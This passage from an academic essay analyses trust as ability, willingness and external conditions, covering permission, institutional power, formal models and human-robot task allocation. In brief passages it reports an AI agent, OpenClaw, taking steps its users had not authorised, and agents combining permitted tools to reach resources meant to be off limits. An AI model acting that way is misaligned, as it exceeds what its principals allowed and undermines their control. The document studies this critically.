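where $D$ again stands for doing the task and $A$, $W$ and $E$ for the three conditions. The equation follows from the rules of probability, given that each condition is necessary. It also has an advantage over simply multiplying three separate numbers, because it allows for the fact that skilled nurses may be more willing.

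Furlong describes the general position behind this reply in a paper on trust in economic thought. On a Bayesian view, a person's subjective probability already reflects every belief that matters for the decision. The manager's estimate of "about a half" therefore already takes into account the nurse's training and the missing signature, and the manager can revise it as news comes in. Mr Brown's questions don't count against this view, because a bookmaker also studies a horse's form before setting the odds, and the odds still express a probability.

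This reply seems right. The argument from remedies shows that a single number is too little to act on, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with probabilities. A separate theory of trust might still add information about causes. Suppose the hospital sends its weakest nurses on the injection course. Trained nurses may then have a worse record than untrained ones, even if the course helps everyone who takes it. A manager who looked only at these success rates would cancel the course. To choose a remedy, the manager has to know what causes success. The belief that this nurse lacks the skill injections require includes that causal information, which a list of probabilities leaves out.

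If defenders of a purely probabilistic account of trust add a causal model, they will in effect adopt Castelfranchi and Falcone's division, because the model's variables will be ability, willingness and external conditions, or something very like them. The only remaining disagreement will be about whether to call the result "trust".

Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that two trustors, or the same trustor on two occasions, might face the same overall chance of success and decide differently, depending on where the doubt lies. One may say "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed", and another that the task is easy but the person isn't trustworthy enough. This claim is harder to fit into a Bayesian account than their others, because standard decision theory implies that equal chances and equal stakes call for the same choice. If people accept a doubtful pharmacy but refuse a doubtful nurse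 at the same odds, the overall probability will not predict what they do.

Castelfranchi and Falcone offer this as a possibility and report no experiment. One would be hard to run because the stakes are seldom equal. A reluctant nurse might skip the injection and record it as done, whereas an empty cabinet is easy to notice. This difference may be why a manager would rather take a risk with the pharmacy than with the nurse.

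Castelfranchi and Falcone's disagreement with Williamson also depends on what the theory is for, since they point out that a description can be adequate for one purpose and not for another. A banker pricing a loan may need only $p$, but someone who wants to win the banker's confidence, or a swindler who wants to fake the signs of honesty, has to know which beliefs to influence. Dividing trust into beliefs also helps to show where it is unreasonable. A manager may have solid evidence of a nurse's skill but none of the nurse's willingness, and the overall number can hide this gap. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the unsupported part of the trust "faith".

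Cohen's defence of Williamson's redundancy claim is more damaging because it separates what trust is from what produces it. A banker might expect repayment because of arithmetic, long acquaintance or a gut feeling. If trust just means having a favourable expectation and accepting the risk, then it is a calculated bet in all three cases, and the word remains redundant. Cohen applies this argument to Mayer and colleagues' definition as well as to Gambetta's. It seems to apply to Castelfranchi and Falcone too, since their beliefs could be treated as a detailed account of what produces a favourable expectation. They would answer that the beliefs are components of trust, not its causes. But the manager has the same beliefs and makes the same decision on either description, so it is hard to see what evidence could show which is right.

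### Reliance and betrayal

Cohen avoids Williamson's argument by defining trust differently. He says that trusting someone to do something means relying on their *commitment* to do it. This leads to a common objection in philosophy, that many theories of trust, including Castelfranchi and Falcone's, describe reliance and leave out trust.

The objection, which goes back to Baier's work in 1986, rests on the difference between betrayal and disappointment. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes a 2014 example by the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a friend trusted with a precious vase carelessly breaks it, the owner may be angry and ask for an apology. If the vase was on a shelf that collapses, the owner may be just as upset, but it would be absurd to feel betrayed by the shelf. Hawley explains the difference by commitment,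 since on her account trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, argues against her account and then suggests a way to repair it, so the exact role of commitment remains in dispute.

Someone can believe that an agent is able and willing to do a task, and that external conditions allow it, even if the agent has made no commitment to do it. Suppose a nurse tidies the drug cabinet every evening at nine, only because they like order, and the manager gets into the habit of checking the stock just afterwards. The manager believes that the nurse can and will tidy the cabinet, and that nothing will get in the way. One evening the nurse doesn't bother. The manager is inconvenienced, but has no right to complain. By Hawley's standard, the manager was relying on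 the nurse without trusting them, even though every condition in the theory was met.

Castelfranchi and Falcone reply, in effect, that philosophers have mistaken one kind of trust for all trust. They aim to describe trust as people ordinarily speak of it, and they refuse to claim that the only true trust is the moral and personal kind that can end in betrayal. Their 1998 paper begins with reliance on objects and tools, which they regard as the most basic form of trust, and works up to forms based on morality and reputation. They also recognise a narrower, "genuine" trust, in which the trustor counts on the trustee to adopt the trustor's goal and help with it. The tidy nurse has not adopted anyone's goal, so this narrower notion would exclude that case too.

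Much of the dispute is therefore about terminology, but not all of it. A nurse who has promised to give the injection is less likely to drop the intention, which helps the manager predict what will happen, and the theory can count this in favour of persistence. But the promise also gives the manager a claim on the nurse if the injection never happens, which no estimate of the chance of success can provide. Durante includes the trustee's motives, such as friendship or reciprocity, among the things a trustor evaluates. This only partly accounts for the claim, because a friend may have every reason to help without having agreed to. Prediction is enough for deciding which nurse to send tonight, but not for deciding tomorrow whether someone owes the patient an apology.

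The two sides also disagree about contracts and surveillance. Cohen holds that a trustor who relies on being able to compel or monitor the trustee is, to that extent, not trusting them. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that such measures support a different facet of trust rather than replace it. If the manager puts a camera over the drug cabinet, Cohen would say there is now less trust on the ward. Castelfranchi and Falcone would say the manager is relying less on the nurse's character and more on the camera, which the manager has to trust.

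### Can anyone trust an artificial agent?

If trust requires goodwill or a commitment, probably nobody can trust a piece of software. According to Donati, most philosophers who have written about the question think nobody can. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that trust holds between peers, and that no AI system is a person's peer. Mark Ryan would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Fabio Fossa reasons that people can betray a trust because they choose among purposes, whereas an artefact has only the purposes its designers gave it. Its failures are therefore malfunctions, and the user should feel let down as the owner of the vase feels let down by the shelf.

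The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports a 1996 remark by Karen Jones that people can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial". By artificial agents she probably meant firms and government bodies, which she thought had wills in a generous sense of the word.

Other philosophers have tried to give accounts of trust that cover AI. Simion and Kelp, whose 2023 account Donati describes, treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet the obligations that come with a thing's function, which requires no human psychology. What makes a system trustworthy therefore depends on its job. A credit-scoring program should be able to explain why it turned down a mortgage, but a diagnostic program may not need to give explanations to patients who couldn't follow them. Zanotti and colleagues argue that trust in people and trust in AI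 are distinct but share a core that includes reliability and an ethical dimension. Donati places autonomous systems somewhere between people and objects. In her view, a driverless car that swerves towards one pedestrian and away from another has done something more morally serious than a shelf that gives way, even if the car isn't a moral agent.

Durante traces part of the disagreement to predictability. People who think artificial agents can only be relied on, not trusted, tend to assume that these agents should be fully predictable. Defenders of trust answer that interacting agents always produce some outcomes nobody foresaw, so users must accept uncertainty much as they do with people.

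Fossa's argument bears most directly on the three conditions. If a program could only pursue the purpose its designers gave it, a user would need to check its ability and its circumstances, but not its willingness. The students' complaints about OpenClaw suggest that those two checks are not enough, because neither a lack of ability nor an obstacle explains why the agent took steps they would not have authorised. A user can agree with Fossa that the agent betrayed nobody and still need to ask what it will do with its abilities, which Castelfranchi and Falcone would call a question about its disposition.

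## Opportunity and permission: what the third condition covers

OpenClaw took steps the students had not authorised because nothing prevented it. A missing authorisation evidently works differently from an obstacle, yet accounts of trust tend to put both under "external factors". Falcone and Castelfranchi's formula for the degree of trust has a term for opportunity but none for permission. They require only that the trustor believe the circumstances are not too strongly against the task.

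On the ward, a nurse could lack the opportunity to give an injection because the patient is away having an X-ray, lack resources because the drug is out of stock, or face interference from a colleague who takes the last vial. Any of these external factors will prevent the injection. A doctor's missing signature is also an external factor, but it may not prevent the injection, because the nurse may still be able to give it without permission.

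### Is opportunity separate from ability?

The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that "he can" may mean that someone has the ability, has the opportunity, or has both and could act here and now. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, points out that "able" has the same three uses. A British citizen is able to apply for a British passport, in the sense of having the opportunity, even if they couldn't fill in the form correctly. Another philosopher, Alfred Mele, wrote that he was able to golf but not just then, because he was in his office, which was too small for a golf course.

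Philosophers often call Mele's lasting ability a *general* ability and contrast it with the *specific* ability to do something here and now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with two equally well-trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a ball and racket and has the specific ability to serve. The other is miles from a court with no racket and has only the general ability.

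If "able" in the three-part division meant specific ability, which already includes opportunity, an empty drug cabinet would make both the ability condition and the separate opportunity condition fail. Falcone and Castelfranchi seem to mean general ability, since they describe it as internal powers, skills and know-how. But they add that the trustee must have these "under the given conditions", which makes ability depend partly on circumstances again.

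How the two kinds of ability are related is itself in dispute. Some philosophers treat specific ability as general ability plus something further, such as an opportunity. Others start from specific ability, and say that a person is generally able to do something if they have the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. This view is easier to see in symbols. Let $S$ be the set of circumstances in which the nurse would succeed on trying, $N$ the set of circumstances that count as normal for the task, and $c$ the circumstances tonight. Then

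$$\text{general ability: } N \subseteq S, \qquad \text{specific ability: } c \in S.$$

Nobody succeeds in every normal case, so the first condition should be read loosely. A generally able nurse on a normal night, with $c$ in $N$, also has the specific ability. Opportunity then means that tonight is normal enough, and what counts as ability depends on what the manager considers normal. If $N$ includes only adults with easy veins, a dehydrated infant is an unfavourable circumstance, but if $N$ includes infants, a nurse who fails with them lacks the ability.

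An example from Kittle shows how much this choice matters. Four people can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and any music will do for Margot. In a silent room none of them has the opportunity, but their general abilities still differ, because Margot's covers many more situations than Marvin's. If someone puts on a string quartet, Mary can't memorise the cards, and it seems equally fair to say that she lacks the ability to do it to classical music or the opportunity to do it to heavy metal.

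There is no single correct boundary between ability and opportunity, but a trustor still has good reason to draw one, because the evidence for each is different and goes out of date at a different rate. A certificate earned five years ago may still be good evidence that a nurse can give injections in normal conditions, so a manager can check it once. The certificate is no evidence about whether the drug is in stock, which the manager has to check every time.

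Some obstacles are temporary but internal. A trained nurse with a fever may have hands too shaky to give an injection, even though the drug is available and the doctor has authorized it. Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The nurse still has the general ability to give injections but has lost the narrow ability for the evening. A manager who asks only about training, intentions and surroundings would miss this problem, unless "able" includes being fit to do the task that evening.

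Opportunities also come and go. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, model this with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up and produce tokens that stand for resources or conditions. An action is *enabled* when all the tokens it needs are in place. If $M$ is the current distribution of tokens and $m_A(t)$ is the set of agents capable of action $t$, then

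$$\text{can}_M(a,t) \iff a \in m_A(t) \ \text{and}\ t \text{ is enabled at } M.$$

Agent $a$ can therefore act only if it has both the capability and the opportunity, as in the fullest of Austin's three senses. Marino and colleagues separately define an action as *realisable* if it is enabled in some state that can still be reached. If a delivery is due at eight, an injection that is impossible at seven is still realisable, so the manager can wait. If the manufacturer has stopped making the drug, the injection is not realisable and the manager needs a different treatment. The model also covers interference, because one agent's action can use up a token that another agent needs.

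### Permission

A missing signature stops the nurse from giving an injection only if it takes away the opportunity or makes the nurse unwilling. The cabinet may stay locked, or the nurse may respect the rule or fear punishment. Otherwise, the nurse will give the injection without authorisation.

Write $O$ for opportunity, including resources and the absence of interference, $P$ for permission, and $D_{\text{proper}}$ for doing the task as the rules require. With $D$, $A$ and $W$ as before,

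$$D \rightarrow (A \wedge W \wedge O), \qquad D_{\text{proper}} \rightarrow (A \wedge W \wedge O \wedge P).$$

A manager deciding which nurse to send wants the injection done properly, and should wait if the form is unsigned. For a manager worried about what an unsupervised nurse might do, an unsigned form offers no protection beyond the lock on the cabinet and the nurse's respect for the rule. Treating permission as one more necessary condition would lead this manager to conclude wrongly that no injection can happen without a signature.

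The same choice between locks and rules arises in software. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt write rules for groups of programs that have different builders and conflicting goals, and that may break the rules by accident or on purpose. They specify what each program is physically capable of separately from what it is permitted to do, and add rules for enforcement. In an automated auction, the designer can block forbidden bids before they reach the auctioneer, or let them through and punish the bidder, for instance by barring it from other auctions or damaging its reputation.

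Computer scientists call physical prevention *regimentation*. The trustor doesn't have to judge whether the trustee respects rules, because nobody can break them. Regimentation also removes the trustee's discretion. For example, a cabinet that opens only for signed prescriptions will stay shut even when a patient is dying and the doctor can't be reached.

### The power to marry a couple

Some tasks depend on rules more strictly. Anyone can read out a marriage service, but only certain people can marry a couple by doing so. In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave an influential formal account of this kind of power, starting from the fact that one act can *count as* another within an institution. Raising a hand counts as making a bid at an auction, and banging a table with a mallet counts as closing a meeting. As Artikis and colleagues explain, a person who bangs the mallet closes the meeting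 only if they have the institutional power to do so.

Jones and Sergot therefore distinguished institutional power from both permission and the practical possibility of carrying out the act. An English court case of 1923, reported by the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association, shows what can happen without that power. A Roman Catholic priest, Father Grogan, had married two members of a touring theatrical company, though he knew he was not authorised to. He told them to marry before a registrar as soon as they could. When the wife, Cicely Percival, later asked the court to restore her conjugal rights, it dismissed her suit and declared the marriage invalid. Grogan had been able and willing to perform the ceremony, and nobody had stopped him, but the couple were still not legally married. He also lacked permission, since performing a marriage ceremony without authority was, as the judge pointed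 out, a felony.

In other cases a person has the power without the permission. According to Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich's *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers under canon law but may not use them. The medieval Church required couples to have banns read before a wedding, yet a marriage without banns was still valid. A person can also have permission without the power. For example, an actor may perform a wedding for two other actors on stage, but this does not make them married.

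For a trustor, a lack of power is usually more serious than a lack of permission. Suppose the ward manager asks the nurse to get the injection authorised. The nurse could forge the doctor's signature, but the injection would still be unauthorised, because only someone with the power to authorise the drug can do so. Power, like ability, is necessary for institutional tasks such as this one, but it has to come from the institution and can't be gained through training.

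An agent without permission may still succeed in acting, which can leave the trustor with a different problem. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes eFLINT, a language for writing rules that computers can apply. Its designers wanted to represent both power and permission, and they note that someone can lack permission to do something but still have the power to do it. Their example of a power is signing a purchase agreement, which creates an obligation to pay. If a company forbids its buyer to spend more than £10,000 and the buyer signs a binding contract for more, the company can discipline the buyer but still owes the supplier the money.

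Sileno and colleagues observe that database privileges and similar controls generally treat permission to do something on the system as equivalent to the power to do it. This is reasonable when the system refuses every unpermitted command, but less so for online markets, where people can commit fraud that the rules prohibit by combining transactions the system accepts with steps taken elsewhere.

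Listing who holds which power is not always enough either. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticise a computer model that gives any professor the power to oblige a student to write a conference paper. The model identifies who holds the power but does not explain what it means to be able to exercise it. A program deciding whether to trust the professor with this task would need information about what the professor must do to create the obligation.

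### When rules and abilities get out of step

People can also keep a power or a duty after losing the means to act on it. Marino and colleagues give the example of someone who has a legal right to move freely in a building but can't leave because of barriers. The right is worthless to that person even though nobody has broken a rule.

Their main example is a simplified sale, loosely based on a real dispute over a *Star Wars* Lego collection. An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them and, once the owner gives the instruction, a duty to do so. If the broker goes bankrupt, the power to sell lapses and a creditor may seize the goods. This can go wrong in several ways:

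- The broker goes bankrupt after receiving the instruction but before selling. The goods are still in the shop, so the broker can physically sell them without any power to do so. Marino and colleagues call this an *illegitimate ability*.
- The creditor seizes the goods. The broker still has a duty to sell them but can no longer fulfil it.
- The broker sells the goods as planned. The power to sell them continues, though there is nothing left to sell.

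An owner who asked only whether external factors "permit" the sale would get a misleading answer in each case, because either the contract or the contents of the shop would allow the sale while the other would prevent it.

Marino and colleagues see both kinds of mismatch in AI agents. An agent with permission to use certain tools may combine them to reach things its designers meant to make inaccessible. Marino and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the Hugging Face platform as an example. In the opposite case, someone gives an agent a task without connecting it to the tools the task needs. The agent then has a duty it can't perform, and a trustor who blames its competence will misidentify the cause of the failure.

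They propose that a well-designed system should be *aligned*, meaning that agents can do only what they have the power to do, and can still act on every power and duty they hold. Requiring that duties be possible seems sensible. The limit on abilities is much more demanding, because a hospital could meet it only by locking away everything a nurse has no authority to use. It also requires a power for every action in the model, although Sileno and colleagues note that people may be permitted to do ordinary things, such as smoking, without anyone giving them a power. The limit may suit a software agent with access to a few tools better than it suits a person.

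### A table for dividing up work

In 2024, Centeio Jorge and two colleagues applied the third condition in a method called Interdependence and Trust Analysis, which helps designers of human-machine teams decide who should do what. An earlier method compared only the team members' capacities. The new one adds willingness and external factors, because a person may not want to do a task they are good at, and some tasks that a machine does well may be ones it should not be allowed to do.

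The designer first splits the job into small subtasks. Each subtask has three possible performers: the human alone, the machine alone, or both together. The designer marks each performer with a tick or a cross under three headings, "Can?", "Will?" and "Ext. factors". A performer is feasible only if it gets all three ticks.

The worked example is a person and a robot making chips. They have to wash, peel, chop and fry the potatoes, and the robot is not allowed to hold a knife. The entries for chopping are as follows:

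| Performer | Can? | Will? | External factors? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The table then shows which of five arrangements are possible: the human alone, the human with the machine's support, the machine alone, the machine with the human's support, or a joint effort that needs both. For chopping, the only possible arrangement is the human alone. The human doesn't want to peel alone but is happy to share the work, so the machine can peel alone or with the human's support, or the two can peel jointly. When several arrangements are possible, the designer chooses between them.

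In this example, willingness depends on the role as well as the task. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also imagine a person who would rather carry a light object alone than with a robot, but would welcome the robot's help with a heavy one. A single score for someone's willingness to carry things would not show this difference.

The cross for the knife marks a lack of permission, but a missing knife would get the same cross. This doesn't matter if the designer only wants to know who can properly chop the potatoes. To decide what to do next, however, the designer needs to know whether to buy a knife or consider whether the safety rule is right. The cross also doesn't show whether the robot will follow the rule, so the designer still has to find that out if the robot can pick up the knife and nothing prevents it from doing so.

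The heading also covers workload and emotional state, which Centeio Jorge and colleagues count as external factors, along with the team's setting and the physical environment. A frightened or exhausted person would presumably get a cross there, although fear is internal. In the chips example, they record the person's fear of getting burnt under willingness. Centeio Jorge later used a simulated rescue to test how people respond to robots that take account of their willingness. The examples of external factors in that study were permissions and physical obstacles, which fit the name better.

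### What the experts made of it

Centeio Jorge and colleagues first tried the table in two interviews, each with a pair of researchers who study how people and machines work together. The pairs filled in an early version that required 24 entries for every subtask. The researchers found it overwhelming, and the team cut the number of performers to three in the final version, which requires nine entries.

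Two firefighters and three researchers then tested the final version in an online focus group. They had twenty minutes to plan a search for people inside a burning building that firefighters could not enter. A robot could go in, moving by itself or under remote control, and scan the rooms, but a firefighter had to check the scans.

The group completed the table and agreed on the result, and four of the five said it would help with planning. Two singled out external factors as useful. One of them expected the heading to matter more as regulation grows. This person also liked being able to explain that a machine was able and willing but that "we just cannot let that AI do that right now", a case that a comparison of capacities leaves out.

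The participants had more trouble with the definitions. They made 23 comments about what the roles meant, 11 about the subtasks and 10 about the three headings. They couldn't agree, for instance, on whether a remote-controlled robot and its operator were doing the task jointly or the operator was doing it with the robot's support. The comments about the headings are more relevant to the three-part division. One participant could not tell whether to judge a firefighter's willingness as if the external obstacles weren't there. A firefighter who would gladly enter the building if it were safe, but doesn't intend to enter it now, could get either mark under "Will?".

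The designers could reduce this confusion by telling users to judge willingness as if the task were possible and permitted. But this would not remove it entirely, because people form intentions based on what they think they can do and are allowed to do. Someone who has never had the chance to enter a burning building may not know whether they would.

Some participants wanted more than a tick or a cross. Others asked how to choose between feasible arrangements, and what would happen if a subtask went to the human or the machine. One would not use the table when a situation was changing quickly, which is a serious restriction for firefighters. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest reducing the need for updates by writing the context into the subtask, as in "holding a knife when a human is around". The user then doesn't have to change the entries, but someone still has to notice when a person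 is nearby.

The evaluation had only nine participants, and it is better evidence of whether experts can use the table than of whether the table leads to better teams. No group planned the same job without the external-factors heading, and nobody carried out the resulting plans. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that a dominant member may have influenced the focus group.

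They name three further limits of the table. It relies on the user knowing enough about every team member to fill in every entry. It cannot record doubt, so a designer who is certain that the robot can scan a room and one who only thinks so would both enter a tick. It also leaves out risk, so a robot that might drop a potato and a robot that might miss a person in a burning building can look equally feasible.

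## Formal models: combining the three beliefs

Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for the doubt that ticks and crosses leave out by giving each of the three beliefs a number between 0 and 1 and combining the numbers into a degree of trust. For a trustor $X$, a trustee $Y$ and a task $\tau$, their formula is

$$DoT_{XY\tau} = f\big(DoC_X(Opp_Y(\tau)),\ DoC_X(Ability_Y(\tau)),\ DoC_X(Will_Y(\tau))\big).$$

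Here $DoT$ is the degree of trust and $DoC_X$ is a "degree of credibility", or how strongly $X$ believes that $Y$ has the opportunity, the ability or the willingness to do the task. $X$ relies on $Y$ if $DoT_{XY\tau} > \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is $X$'s threshold. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's examples, 0.95 is strong trust, while 0.6 is just enough for a trustor whose threshold is 0.55.

For simplicity, Falcone and Castelfranchi make the threshold depend only on the trustor's character, so a prudent person has a high threshold and a reckless person has a low one. They also leave out how much the goal is worth. Taken literally, this simplification means the manager would apply the same threshold to a vitamin and to a dangerous drug.

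One possible fix is Coleman's rule for the shipowner's loan, which is to bet when $p/(1-p) > L/G$. This is equivalent to $p > L/(L+G)$, so the threshold rises with the possible loss. A threshold of 0.55 therefore suits a trustor who would lose about 1.2 times as much from a failure as they would gain from a success.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also use each number to represent both the trustor's estimate, such as how willing the trustee seems, and how sure the trustor is of it. A willingness of 0.6 might describe a nurse who has agreed to about six in ten requests for years, or a newcomer the manager has barely met. One refusal should lower the manager's estimate much more for the newcomer than for the experienced nurse.

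### Product, minimum or average

Falcone and Castelfranchi require only that $f$ preserve monotonicity, meaning that a stronger belief in any of the three conditions must not lower the degree of trust. Many rules meet this requirement, including simple ones such as multiplying the numbers, taking the smallest or taking the average.

Suppose the manager puts opportunity at 0.9, ability at 0.95 and willingness at 0.6, with a threshold of 0.55. These beliefs, like the others in the table, are made up for illustration.

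| Opportunity, ability, willingness | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 | 0.513: do not rely | 0.6: rely | 0.82: rely |
| 0, 0.95, 0.95 | 0: do not rely | 0: do not rely | 0.63: rely |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.512: do not rely | 0.8: rely | 0.8: rely |

Averaging hides a missing condition, as it does with Blumberg and Pringle's three factors. In the second row, even an impossible task passes. A rule that treats each condition as necessary must return zero when any of them is missing.

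The function $f$ must also be allowed to stay level when a belief rises, so it can be only weakly monotonic. If $f$ had to rise whenever any belief rose, a very skilled nurse facing an empty cabinet would score higher than a mediocre nurse facing the same cabinet, and at least one of them would score above zero for an impossible task.

Falcone and Castelfranchi add that passing the overall threshold means "analogous conditions" hold for the separate beliefs. This could mean that each belief has its own minimum. A manager could reject anyone who scores below 0.5 on any condition and average the three scores of each remaining person, which would deal with the empty cabinet. But a nurse with scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 would still pass with an average of 0.68, although the product of those scores is only 0.29.

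Taking the minimum sets trust equal to the lowest of the values. This makes some sense if the values are grades, such as how good the nurse's technique is. It works badly if they are probabilities, because it ignores how small doubts add up. The result also depends on how finely the manager divides the conditions. Suppose opportunity is 0.6 because the drug and the doctor each have an independent 0.77 chance of being available. Listing the two separately raises the minimum from 0.6 to 0.77, though nothing on the ward has changed. The product stays at about 0.6.

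The product is correct if the numbers are probabilities and the conditions are independent, meaning that learning about one tells the manager nothing about the others. Without independence, the three probabilities determine only a range for the chance that all three conditions hold. Writing $o$, $a$ and $w$ for the probabilities of opportunity, ability and willingness,

$$\max(0,\ o + a + w - 2)\ \le\ P(O \wedge A \wedge W)\ \le\ \min(o, a, w).$$

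In the first row of the table, the chances of each condition failing are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4. If the failures never coincide, they add up to 0.55, which leaves a 0.45 chance that all three conditions hold. If the two less likely failures happen only when the nurse is unwilling, the chance that all three hold is 0.6. The threshold of 0.55 lies between these limits, so the manager cannot tell from the three numbers alone whether to rely on the nurse. The minimum rule always gives the upper limit, which amounts to assuming that the failures overlap as much as possible.

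### When being trusted changes the trustee

The conditions are probably not independent. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave the interactions between them out of the formula, but in the same paper they argue that being trusted can make a person more committed, prouder of the work and more attentive, and may lead them to study. A nurse who learns that the manager relies on them for difficult patients may want the work more and practise more. Willingness and ability then tend to rise together, and the chance that both are present is higher than the product of their separate chances.

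The manager's decision therefore affects the numbers it is based on. Suppose the nurse's willingness is 0.6 but would rise to 0.7 if the manager handed over the task. The product would then rise from 0.513 to about 0.6, which is above the threshold. A manager who uses the earlier willingness figure will turn down a nurse who would have been good enough, and will never find out. The manager should instead estimate how willing the nurse would be once they had the task.

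Trusting an agent can also make it less reliable. For example, a nurse whose work nobody checks may become careless. *Trust Dynamics* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2004) describes trust as sometimes a self-fulfilling prophecy and sometimes a self-defeating strategy.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, give an example in which an act of trust changes the trustee's intention. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, then share them equally or keep them all. Bob may be an opportunist, who always keeps the money, or an investor, who shares it if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is an active partner. An active Alice invests with probability 0.9 and a passive one with probability 0.3.

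When Bob sees Alice invest, his belief that she is active rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, so he will share if he is an investor. By Bayes' rule, his belief before she invested must have been 2/3, which is just too low for him to share without seeing her invest.

Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be either kind of person. In Huang and colleagues' logic, trust in competence requires that at least one intention open to Bob would bring about the result, while trust in disposition requires that every intention he might actually form would do so. Alice's trust in Bob's competence is therefore 1, because he can certainly share the money, but her trust in his disposition is only 1/2.

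On these definitions, trust in someone's disposition already includes their ability. If Bob were always willing to share but had only an even chance of being able to, trust in his ability and trust in his disposition would both be 1/2. Multiplying them would give 1/4, which counts the same doubt twice. These numbers therefore cannot be used directly in Falcone and Castelfranchi's formula, even though they have the same names as its terms.

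Alice's separate belief about whether Bob will share has a value of 3/8. She does not know exactly how investors decide, so she expects an investor to share only three times in four, and half of 3/4 is 3/8. With a threshold of 0.45, she would invest if she went by her trust in Bob's disposition but not if she went by her belief about what he will do. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to her inaccurate prior knowledge of Bob. The 3/8 figure seems the better guide to what Alice expects when she decides whether to invest, since it uses everything she believes about him.

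Huang and colleagues wanted software to check statements like these. They proved that no algorithm can do so for every system their logic describes, even when the statements concern only one agent's beliefs, partly because beliefs depend on a history that keeps growing. They also identified restricted versions of the problem that a computer can solve.

### Why a friend's trust may not carry over

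Programs that cannot try out every possible partner often rely on recommendations, and many treat trust as transitive, meaning that if $X$ trusts $Y$ and $Y$ trusts $Z$, then $X$ should trust $Z$. Falcone and Castelfranchi think this holds only under strict conditions, even when both cases of trust concern the same task.

In their example, John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings, and Mary trusts Peter to do the same. For John to trust Peter on this basis, he must believe that Mary trusts Peter, and that she is as good at judging organisers as she is at organising. He must also think her threshold for trusting someone is sensible, because a reckless person's trust is a poor recommendation. John can reason this way even if Mary doesn't trust Peter, as long as he believes she does.

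These conditions concern Mary's judgement, but even if she judges correctly, Peter's willingness may depend on who is asking. Falcone and Castelfranchi list friendship, gratitude, shared values and a place in a hierarchy among the reasons someone might be willing to help one person and not another.

Suppose a friend recommends a mechanic who always fits the friend's car in at short notice because the two of them were at school together. You need the same repair just as urgently. The mechanic's skill and the state of the garage are the same for both of you, say 0.95 and 0.9, but willingness might be 0.9 for the friend and 0.6 for you. If we treat the three conditions as independent, multiplying them gives 0.77 for the friend and 0.51 for you. With a threshold of 0.55, the friend is right to rely on the mechanic, but you would be wrong to do the same.

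A friend's recommendation of a mechanic is safer to rely on when the mechanic would help you for the same reason they helped your friend. That reason could be money, or general charity if you have the same need as your friend. But even a similar relationship with the mechanic may not be enough if your friend's confidence makes the mechanic work harder, because your confidence might not have the same effect.

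The same difficulty arises when a trustee passes on parts of a task. Mary may ask Peter to handle registration for the meeting and Alice to find sponsors. John trusts Mary with the whole event, but he should not conclude that he could give Peter and Alice those jobs himself. They may be willing only because Mary asked. Mary may also be making up for their shortcomings, and John would have to be able to do that in her place.

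Falcone and Castelfranchi use this analysis to criticize the work of the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, whose subjective logic calculates how trust passes through a chain of recommendations while allowing for uncertainty. They object that he assesses the recommender only for sincerity, although a sincere friend may be bad at judging mechanics. The point about willingness applies even when the recommender is both sincere and a good judge.

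### Trust without numbers

Another way to make the theory precise is to write it in formal logic. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, define trust by a goal and three beliefs. Agent $i$ trusts agent $j$ to do action $\alpha$ in order to achieve $\varphi$ if

$$Goal(i,\varphi) \wedge B_i\,Capable(j,\alpha) \wedge B_i\,Power(j,\alpha,\varphi) \wedge B_i\,Intends(j,\alpha),$$

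where $B_i$ means "$i$ believes that". In their example, a buyer wants a product and trusts a seller to send it. The buyer believes that the seller is capable of sending it, that sending it will result in the buyer having it, and that the seller intends to send it.

Power in this logic means that the action would achieve the goal, not institutional power such as the power to marry a couple. This definition separates obstacles to the action from obstacles to its result. A seller who is ill may be unable to post the parcel. If there is a postal strike or the address is wrong, the seller can post it but the buyer will not get it. Falcone and Castelfranchi's formula could count both kinds of obstacle as a lack of opportunity. On the ward, the nurse cannot give the injection if the cabinet is empty. If the drug has expired, the nurse can give it but it will not help the patient.

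Herzig and colleagues classify capability and power as external and only intention as internal. In *Trust in complex actions*, Bourdon, Feuillade and colleagues likewise put being capable under "external conditions" and being willing under "internal conditions". Castelfranchi and Falcone, by contrast, include competence in internal trust. The logicians count only what is in the trustee's mind as internal, which brings them closer to Heider, who combined a person's power with the difficulty of the task to give "can". A designer told that a failure was "external" would need to know which classification applies before deciding whether training could help.

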